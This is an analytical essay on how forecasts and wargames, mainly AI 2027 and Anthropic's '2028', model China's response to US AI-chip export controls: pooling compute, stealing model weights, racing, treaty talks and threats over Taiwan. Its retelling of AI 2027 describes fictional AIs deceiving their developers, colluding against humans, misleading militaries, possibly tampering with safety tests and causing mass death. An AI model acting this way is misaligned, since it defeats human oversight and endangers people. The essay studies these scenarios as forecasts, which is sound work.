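# How AI scenarios and wargames expect China to respond to being denied AI chips

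## Chip controls on China, and what scenarios and wargames can show

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines needed to make them. These rules target compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute denial means keeping a country from obtaining advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, or from using such chips remotely.

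How China would respond to compute denial is a question that forecasters and game designers have taken up in some detail. They tend to set it at a time when American companies are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, or to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. In AI 2027, a widely read forecast from 2025, China gathers its chips into one project and steals an American model. Elsewhere it races, bargains or threatens Taiwan. (One trap in the vocabulary: US officials now write "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, as in the rule that VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* describes, so an "SI chip" is an ordinary AI chip.)

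China's response affects whether the controls make anyone safer. One hope behind the controls is that they will lengthen the lead, meaning how far ahead in time one country's or company's best AI is of another's. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check whether its system is misaligned, that is, pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. But China could respond with theft, which might eliminate the lead, or with a blockade, which might matter more than the lead.

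### What the chips are for, and who makes them

Training is the best-known use of AI chips. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well on its data. For the largest models, this occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. This is why theft comes up so often in scenarios where China is short of compute.

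Experiments use chips too. Before a company commits to a big training run, its researchers test new designs and training methods on a smaller scale, and many of the ideas fail. Forecasters who expect AI to do much of this research itself use the term "research multiplier" for how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than with humans alone. Automated researchers can propose ideas very quickly, but testing them takes chips, so a shortage of compute should hold the multiplier down even in a country with excellent models.

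Running a finished model also takes chips. Each copy occupies some share of a chip, so a country with a tenth of its rival's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model at the same speed. Stealing the model doesn't change that ratio. Chips also differ in how well they handle training and running models. Chinese firms had begun to use domestic chips from Huawei and others for running models but still preferred Nvidia's for training, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

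Nvidia, an American company, designs chips and has others make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. An analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, estimates that Nvidia still had 55 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, after several years of controls. Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Cambricon design their own processors, but China lacks the factories to make enough of them. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, was running at 98 per cent of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year. New factories need advanced equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan, and American lawmakers want those two governments to tighten their own controls on selling it.

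The United States can therefore restrict China's chip supply at several points. It controls the designs directly, and its "foreign direct product" rules also cover chips that other countries make with American technology, which brings Taiwan's factories under American export law. A dispute about chips easily becomes a story about Taiwan because a war there would threaten the American supply along with everyone else's.

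Because chips vary so much in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing power. Before the newest American rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms could use about one million H100-equivalents in overseas data centres at the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. The unit is a little crude because it measures only processing power. The newer H200 counts as one H100, even though its larger and faster memory makes it better for many jobs.

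### The controls, from 2022 to November 2026

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced limits on China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips with military uses (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The policy has restricted both finished chips and the tools to make them ever since.

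The first large tightening came a year later, on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) presented it as a reinforcement of the 2022 rules. The original test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so a chip with slower links could pass with its processing power intact. The new test used performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* adds that the licensing requirements now covered 43 countries, because chips had been reaching China through intermediaries. The rule also barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, a phrase that later caused trouble.

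On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security returned to restricting manufacturing with *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The package included new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Without this memory, even a good Chinese processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the package was meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

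The Biden administration made one more attempt in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled chips across most of the world. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that the rule also covered the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

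The policy then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, one generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chip, which then goes to the United States for inspection and a 25 per cent duty before going to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, officials would judge each application to export such chips from the United States to China on its merits instead of presuming that they should refuse it. Under the rule's strict conditions, an exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, an independent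 American laboratory must test the chips, and the sale may not delay any American order.

The decision to allow some chip sales to China rests on a theory of how China responds to denial. According to Tom's Hardware, American officials seem to have concluded that a total ban was speeding up China's effort to build its own chips, and that offering second-best American chips might slow that effort, which could work only if China bought them.

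Chinese companies mostly did not buy the H200, because their government did not let them. It had already intervened in the summer of 2025, when the Chinese internet regulator informally told ByteDance and Alibaba to pause new orders of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to fit under the American limits, and summoned Nvidia's managers over alleged security problems. Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, citing the Financial Times, reports that after Trump's H200 decision officials considered making each buyer explain why a domestic chip would not do. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese companies might be allowed to buy fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training only.

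By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This figure is uncertain because it comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, whose report CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. Demand was strong, with a server containing eight H200s on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier. The report attributes the refusal to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. The government's actions would also fit worries about hidden weaknesses in the chips, or a wish to keep something back for trade talks.

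Meanwhile, Chinese companies had begun renting chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. This remote access looked legal for years. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau had advised that a company selling computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the export rules. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries filled with Nvidia chips, many of them for Chinese tenants.

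On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule to close this route. It took effect on official publication on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100-equivalents. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same conversion, citing TechCrunch. VOA's figure of 330 is consistent with this because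 it refers to Nvidia's more advanced chips. The limit is less than 0.1% of the projected million H100-equivalents abroad.

Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the seller meets the reporting requirements. Officials will decide case by case, so much depends on their discretion. The Bureau also now claims that the "for an entity" wording of 2023 already made renting to Chinese companies unlawful. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with open amusement.

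The rule's timing was partly accidental. It came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting chips to China. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, said the controversy drove the rule. Huang was back in his post on 23 November. Nvidia also stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), so the access opened in January had in practice ended before the end of the year.

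Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted. Chinese firms could lose a large share of their AI compute, since one analyst estimates that overseas data centres supplied about 30 per cent of it.

### What a scenario or a wargame can establish

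A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one course of events that its authors find plausible. A wargame, or tabletop exercise, is a game in which people play governments or companies and take turns deciding how to act. People use both to think about situations that have no close precedent, but they can easily draw stronger conclusions than these methods support.

Suppose a scenario has six steps: Washington tightens the controls, Beijing pools its chips, its spies steal a model, the Americans find out, talks fail, and China blockades Taiwan. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, which is generous, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to come true in full. Thinking that added detail makes a scenario more likely is a mistake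 psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

A scenario can be improbable as a whole and still contain likely steps. China might steal a model in many different scenarios, and the probability of theft is the sum over all of them, so it can be high even if each scenario is improbable. A scenario can also get its dates and ending wrong but be right that a country short of chips has strong reasons to steal, so it makes sense to judge each step separately.

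The lack of a comparison is, to my mind's nearest substitute in statistics, a missing control group.

A scenario usually follows only a world in which the United States withholds chips from China, without a comparison scenario in which it sells them. Showing that denial causes theft requires the probability of theft both with and without denial, and a single scenario gives at most a rough sense of the first. China might well steal from American laboratories in either case. It might even be more eager to steal if it had plentiful chips, because it could run more copies of the models it stole.

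Scenarios are useful because writing one requires more specific claims than "China will find a way", which is hard to argue with. Other people can check a claim that China will have a certain number of H100-equivalents in one place by a certain month, sometimes immediately. For example, a scenario that assumes Beijing grabs every American chip it can get has to account for the 600,000 in Hong Kong.

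In a wargame, the players choose the moves, so they can surprise the designer and react to one another in ways that a lone writer may miss. But the designer still decides which moves are available, how many months a stolen model saves, and whether a blockade succeeds. If the rules make stolen weights very valuable and domestic chip factories very slow, sensible players will steal, and their choice mostly reflects the rules. When Americans play the Chinese leadership, their decisions also reflect what they believe about China, and they don't risk losing their jobs or a war if they choose badly, as real leaders do.

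A wargame designer could in principle supply the comparison that scenarios lack by running the same game with scarce chips and again with plentiful ones. But a handful of games would be too few to separate the effect of the chips from luck. If each team playing China were exactly as likely as not to threaten Taiwan, at least three teams out of four would do so 31 per cent of the time. A hundred games would largely remove the effect of luck, but they would still measure only how often such players make the threat under such rules. Neither scenarios nor wargames can give the probability that the real Chinese government will act in a particular way. Both offer arguments about cause and effect, whose strength depends on their premises.

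### Five responses

The scenarios and games depict five main responses. China may pool the chips, researchers and data of many organisations in one project. It may steal the weights of American models. It may race harder towards AGI, with more money, more domestic chips and perhaps less attention to safety. It may seek an agreement with the United States that limits what both countries build or restores its access to chips. Or it may threaten or use force over Taiwan, putting at risk the chip factories on which American AI depends.

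Distillation is similar to stealing a model's weights, but it does not require a break-in. A developer copies some of the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without obtaining the weights.

China can combine these responses, and some of them work much better together. Stolen weights are of little use without the chips to run them, which pooling could provide, and threatening Taiwan may be a way to get an agreement on better terms. Other responses conflict, since a government caught stealing will find it harder to negotiate. The order also matters, because China would have more to offer in talks, and less reason to make threats, if it first used pooling and theft to get close to parity.

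## AI 2027: China pools its chips, steals a model and stays close behind

*AI 2027* (2025), a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, includes all five responses. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the result and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to the web edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, so they aren't recommending what happens in the story.

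The two main companies are fictional. OpenBrain leads in the United States, three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, and DeepCent, which stands in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, leads in China. OpenBrain builds a series of models (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on), each of which speeds up research on the next. A country that falls behind therefore tends to fall further behind, which worries China's leaders throughout. The story splits into two endings in October 2027.

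### Mid-2026: one project, one site

When China enters the story, it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 3 million H100-equivalents, and its best models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. AI 2027 attributes the compute shortage to export controls and a lack of government support. China's own chips are about three years behind the best from Taiwan and harder to work with.

The 3 million is double what China had a year earlier. The authors expect the extra 1.5 million to come from three sources:

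| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 | 7.5 |
| Huawei 910Cs | 2 million | 800,000 | 0.4 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | about 1 million | 250,000 | 0.25 |

The smuggled chips make up only 2 per cent of the new chips but 30 per cent of the new compute, so a fairly small leak in the controls matters a lot. The legal imports look low in hindsight, at less than half the processing power of the H200s that Beijing has left waiting in Hong Kong. The scenario's China, by contrast, seems to take whatever chips it can get.

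The General Secretary had preferred manufacturing to software and tried to avoid a big push on AI. But hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race towards AGI, and he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research, which takes about a year. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing up tasks, so that one data centre might train a new model while another runs experiments. Eventually all the best researchers join a collective that DeepCent leads.

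The government also concentrates chips in a new Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for researchers. The collective now uses almost 50 per cent of China's AI compute, and over 80 per cent of new chips go to the zone. The shares aren't higher because much of the older compute runs recommendation algorithms and other everyday services, or sits in small clusters far apart, and because companies had already secured many large orders of new chips for other uses. The zone has enough power for what would be the largest single cluster in the world, but it is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it.

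*Why America Wins*, a later post by the AI Futures Project, explains why pooling helps so much. An AI developer's strength depends on the compute in its own project, and both countries spread their compute over many companies. The post puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent. A Chinese national project with 10 per cent would have ten times DeepSeek's compute, and about as much as a leading American company, without China obtaining any more chips. China can make this jump only once, and afterwards the project can grow no faster than the country's chip supply.

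### February 2027: the theft of Agent-2

China's models are also weaker, so they help its researchers less, and pooling chips doesn't solve that. In early 2026, Agent-1 already makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. Algorithmic progress means better ways of turning compute into capable models, and AI 2027 counts it as about half of all AI progress. China is therefore losing ground on algorithms as well as chips, and a stolen model would at once give its researchers the same help that OpenBrain's get.

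The Chinese cyber force thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights with help from spies inside the company, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. So the leaders debate whether to steal Agent-1 now, though it will soon be out of date, or wait for a better model and risk no longer being able to get in.

China waits, and gets a stronger model as a result. By January 2027 Agent-2 can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and in February the Chinese leadership orders its theft. AI 2027 describes how the attackers get into 25 servers running the model with an insider's administrator credentials, which the insider may or may not have handed over willingly. They copy about 4 per cent of the weights from each server, slowly enough to avoid a big spike in network traffic, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. A later section considers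 whether China could do this to a real company and how much it would gain.

An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's traffic notices the transfer, and the company tells the White House. In retaliation, the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By now 40 per cent of China's AI compute is in the CDZ, which DeepCent has cut off from outside networks, so pooling has also made China's chips easier to defend. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

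DeepCent now has OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, and about half of OpenBrain's compute. Its chips are a mixture of types that are hard to connect, and many of them can't use Nvidia's software, so training runs are slower and fail more often. The stolen model makes up for part of the chip shortage by helping to fix these problems. The work takes a lot of effort and testing, which Agent-2 is good at, and within a month or so DeepCent is using its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

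The cyber force was right to expect only one chance. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections to the outside, so a similar theft would take more than three months. One last spy keeps sending algorithmic secrets to Beijing until American wiretaps catch the spy in the summer.

### August 2027: two months behind

Over the next few months OpenBrain automates most of its research. By August the CDZ holds 5 million H100-equivalents, which AI 2027 puts at 60 per cent of China's stock. That implies a national total of a little over 8 million, nearly three times as many as in mid-2026. But China's share of world compute has fallen from 12 to 10 per cent because other countries have built even faster. American companies have 70 per cent, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent.

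DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of compute. Its research multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. OpenBrain had reached 10 in June, which fits AI 2027's statement that China is two months behind. At multipliers between 10 and 25, OpenBrain would make 20 to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months, which is why officials on both sides treat the gap as a military matter.

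The White House has just tightened the chip controls again, so Beijing expects the gap to grow. The doves suggest trying harder to steal the weights, perhaps by physically getting into a data centre. The hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. They seem to want to bring the Americans down to China's level, since AI 2027 never mentions them capturing working factories for China's use.

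China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, which it has reason to want while it is losing. The approaches lead nowhere; the diplomats have been considering what such a treaty might look like, but American officials would rather extend their lead. American contingency plans include giving OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals and, as a last resort, bombing those in China.

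### The first ending: a refused pause and a sham treaty

In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, its newest model, is misaligned and secretly working against them. A whistleblower tells the press. China joins European countries, India, Israel and Russia in calling for a pause. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model. Those in favour say the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is just two months behind. In the first ending they win six votes to four.

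By November DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary is desperate for both countries to slow down. He understands that an American superintelligence could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public supports talks, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the president he has no reason to stop when he is winning, and he agrees.

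American politicians who doubt that a pause would work tend to fear that China would keep going while America stopped. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique, quotes Vice President Vance wondering whether China would pause if the United States did, and argues that the scenario has failed to make people like him take the idea seriously. As a point about persuasion, the criticism seems fair. A reader who mainly remembers that China stole a model and stayed close behind will conclude that America must hurry, even though in the plot China asks to stop and America refuses.

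Both governments soon lose control of events. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, is loyal to Agent-4. The Chinese model, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so both militaries hand over more control and rapidly build robot factories. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace both countries' systems. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs that designed it, though the governments believe it cares about Americans and Chinese alike. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

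### The second ending: five times the compute

In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts off Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1's research multiplier is 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead because of the switch. By December 2027 the American and Chinese models are about equally capable.

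Meanwhile the US president has used the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the next five largest American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. In AI 2027's account, brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek's did. But by now AIs do all the research in both countries, so the side with more compute should pull ahead.

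China expects this and wants both sides to slow down, and it considers going to war if it can't get a slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that it was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss a halt, a joint research project and an international inspection body, and both countries have been working on ways to verify an agreement. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the verification. The United States tightens its export controls again and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that report the chips' location.

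The compute gap then leads to the most dangerous Chinese decision in the story. DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it needs a quick way to align the model without making it much less capable. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. DeepCent has even less expertise in aligning AGI than OpenBrain had the previous August. It picks a method that everyone in the room thinks is likely to work, but the method fails.

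OpenBrain can be more careful because it can regain its lead. With five times DeepCent's compute, it has a research multiplier of 200 by February 2028, when DeepCent's is 150. American cyberattacks also slow the Chinese project, by about 25 per cent at first and later by 40 per cent. This is the scenario's best case for chip controls, since the compute advantage lets the leader spend a few months on safety without losing. But the same advantage makes DeepCent rush. When OpenBrain builds a superintelligence called Safer-4 in April 2028, some of the researchers beg for more time to check it, but the company continues because DeepCent is so close.

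At a summit in June, the Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer a set of tests for China to run itself. China has its older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have tampered with the tests, and the talks get no further.

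In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it doesn't care about China and offers to betray the country for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4, which is aligned with its American overseers, gets most of those resources and the freedom to act as it likes on Earth, because its side is stronger. The two AIs also draft a public peace treaty that requires both countries to replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, an AI whose first priority is to enforce the treaty. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both governments agree to the treaty because it gives them practically everything they want.

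The replacement of the chips begins in August 2028, and the fear of war fades. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China. The government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other countries join a world government that the United States effectively controls.

In its summary of the scenario, AI Futures Project concludes that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender. Both endings include a deal, but AIs negotiate both deals, and the Chinese government is destroyed either way. A Chinese official reading the two endings would find little reason to prefer the one in which America slows down.

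### How much of this do chip controls cause?

In AI 2027, China's compute shortage results from both export controls and weak government support, and there is no version of the scenario without the controls. The summary attributes China's lag "in large part" to lack of compute, but the controls may not be the only reason for that lack, since China could also be spending too little on chips.

*Why America Wins* estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without the controls, and that American companies spent about four times as much as Chinese companies on AI chips in 2025. By a rough calculation, American companies therefore get 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6) with the controls, and would get four times as much without them. So most of the gap would remain if the controls were lifted, as would much of China's reason to pool its chips and steal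 a model.

This estimate could easily be too low. Chinese companies might spend far more if they could buy the best chips freely, in which case the controls also explain part of the difference in spending. AI 2027 also expects Chinese compute to become less cost-efficient if the United States closes the loopholes. Still, the effect it estimates is too small for the controls to be the cause of the whole Chinese storyline.

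Some of the plot also suggests that China would steal models and pool its chips even if it had more of them. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years before the theft, and China has been taking algorithmic secrets all along. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2, though it has no notable AGI project that could be short of chips. In the second ending the United States, with 70 per cent of the world's compute, pools its resources in much the same way as soon as its lead starts to shrink. Governments in this story seem to act because they are falling behind, whatever the reason.

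In AI 2027, the chip controls mainly affect China by changing what it expects. In August 2027, new restrictions persuade Beijing that it won't catch up by waiting, which makes a second theft, an attack on Taiwan or a treaty more attractive. But the restrictions aren't the only thing that has changed, since China has also just lost its last spy and OpenBrain's research has sped up. In December, China is most frightened by OpenBrain absorbing its American rivals, which happens before the controls are tightened.

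The scenario assumes that China's leader takes AGI seriously by mid-2026. If he doesn't, China might treat a chip shortage as an ordinary industrial problem, building factories and waiting. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a later essay on Alexander's site Astral Codex Ten, describes China as "blasé" about the possibility that American AI is a year or two ahead. A government with that attitude would be unlikely to risk its best spies, let alone a war, over a two-month gap.

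### The defence of the compute estimate

*Why America Wins* replies to the many readers who thought the scenario underestimated China. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent, and it forecasts that these shares will stay about the same through 2027. China puts two-thirds of its chips into the national project, giving it 10 per cent of the world total, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent.

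These figures differ somewhat from the scenario's. In the scenario, China's entire share is 12 per cent in mid-2026 and 10 per cent in August 2027, when DeepCent uses only about three-quarters of it. China therefore has 50 per cent more compute in the reply than in the scenario, and its national project is larger too. The difference is too small to overturn the plot, but DeepCent's disadvantage in August would be smaller than the scenario suggests.

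The reply is that China can't make up the difference with its own chips in time. AI Futures Project says Huawei can make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but only with TSMC wafers that Huawei will increasingly have to smuggle. If so, much of the scenario's Huawei supply also depends on getting round the controls. SMIC, the domestic alternative, gets fewer working chips from its process, and they perform worse. Catching up fully would require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built.

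Another objection is that China has many talented researchers. AI 2027 responds with a model of automated research in which having 1,000 times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, speeds up progress by only 25 times, because they have to wait for compute to test their ideas. By that estimate, having two to four times as much human talent would make little difference. AI 2027 adds that neither country can stay far ahead on ideas, because algorithmic secrets leak easily through published papers, job changes and espionage. The argument depends on how severe the compute bottleneck is, and AI 2027 calls its own estimates of takeoff speed "highly uncertain".

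*AI 2027* presents its assumptions as generous to China. It assumes that the United States keeps enforcing its controls badly, and that China quickly centralises almost all its compute while American companies barely centralise theirs. By its account, the American advantage grows if any of these assumptions is wrong. Outside estimates agree with it only in part. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the scenario's 3 million, but includes chips that China rents abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling had brought in another 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, which makes the scenario's figure of 450,000 smuggled in a single year look reasonable.

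The authors would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on rules for developing AI. They tell readers who care more about beating China that nothing matters more than enforcing the chip controls. They think bad enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, while good enforcement would give it a strong lead lasting to 2035 or beyond. Astral Codex Ten likewise recommends preserving the American compute advantage and protecting secrets from Chinese espionage. But in the scenario, tighter controls in August 2027 come just before Beijing's most urgent discussion of Taiwan, and the authors' advice doesn't weigh that risk against the longer lead.

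### What the authors claim for it, and the pace so far

Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. After that, AI begins to speed up AI research, and they think events could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than they describe. The theft and everything after it fall in this less certain part. From October 2027 they are guessing at the strategies of AIs more capable than the best humans in most domains, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

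AI 2027 says its writers explored many other branches and aren't especially attached to this one. They wrote the first ending because it seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the second by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't offer the second ending as a plan. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

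Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and found that progress on the measurable ones was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Compute was mostly growing on schedule, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but scores on a well-known coding test had risen more slowly. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent, but the project didn't want compute, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, to dominate the result.

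None of this assesses the China storyline, which begins in mid-2026. But the top American companies turned out to be within about two months of one another instead of three to nine, so Chinese spies would have several nearly equal targets rather than the scenario's one. A company that improved its security after a theft would protect only its own models. The group has since moved on to a newer work, AI 2040, mentioned in the introduction to AXRP's interview with one of the authors, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

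A slower pace would also change China's position. In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65 per cent of that speed, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their paper *Why America Wins* says China could be making significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came that late. The adjusted takeoff would end only shortly before then.

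## Other written scenarios: a China held back, a China that catches up, a China that sabotages

AI 2027 includes all five responses in one story. Other writers tend to pick one or two, depending largely on how much they think a shortage of chips hurts China. Some expect the shortage to hold China back, some expect China to find ways around it, and some think a country that can't catch up would try to stop the leader.

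### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has tightened the chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the rules, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers and argues for tighter controls, so the scenarios are a case for that policy as much as a forecast.

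Chinese developers have far fewer chips than American developers, yet their models are close behind. Anthropic accepts that they have first-rate researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but it attributes much of their success to two workarounds. The first is getting American chips by smuggling them into China or using them in data centres in Southeast Asia. (US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.) The second is distilling American models, which Anthropic says they do through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If Washington stops both, Anthropic expects the chip shortage to start holding back Chinese models.

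China would be severely short of computing power. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei's share could halve without its output falling if Nvidia's output doubled. By another study's estimate, stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

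Anthropic doesn't explain how it gets from there to a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. If the compute behind the best models grew fourfold every year, a country with one-eleventh of the compute would be about 21 months behind. The gap would be shorter if China pooled more of its compute into one model or if American ideas leaked. But Anthropic expects the lead to keep growing, because more compute also speeds up research.

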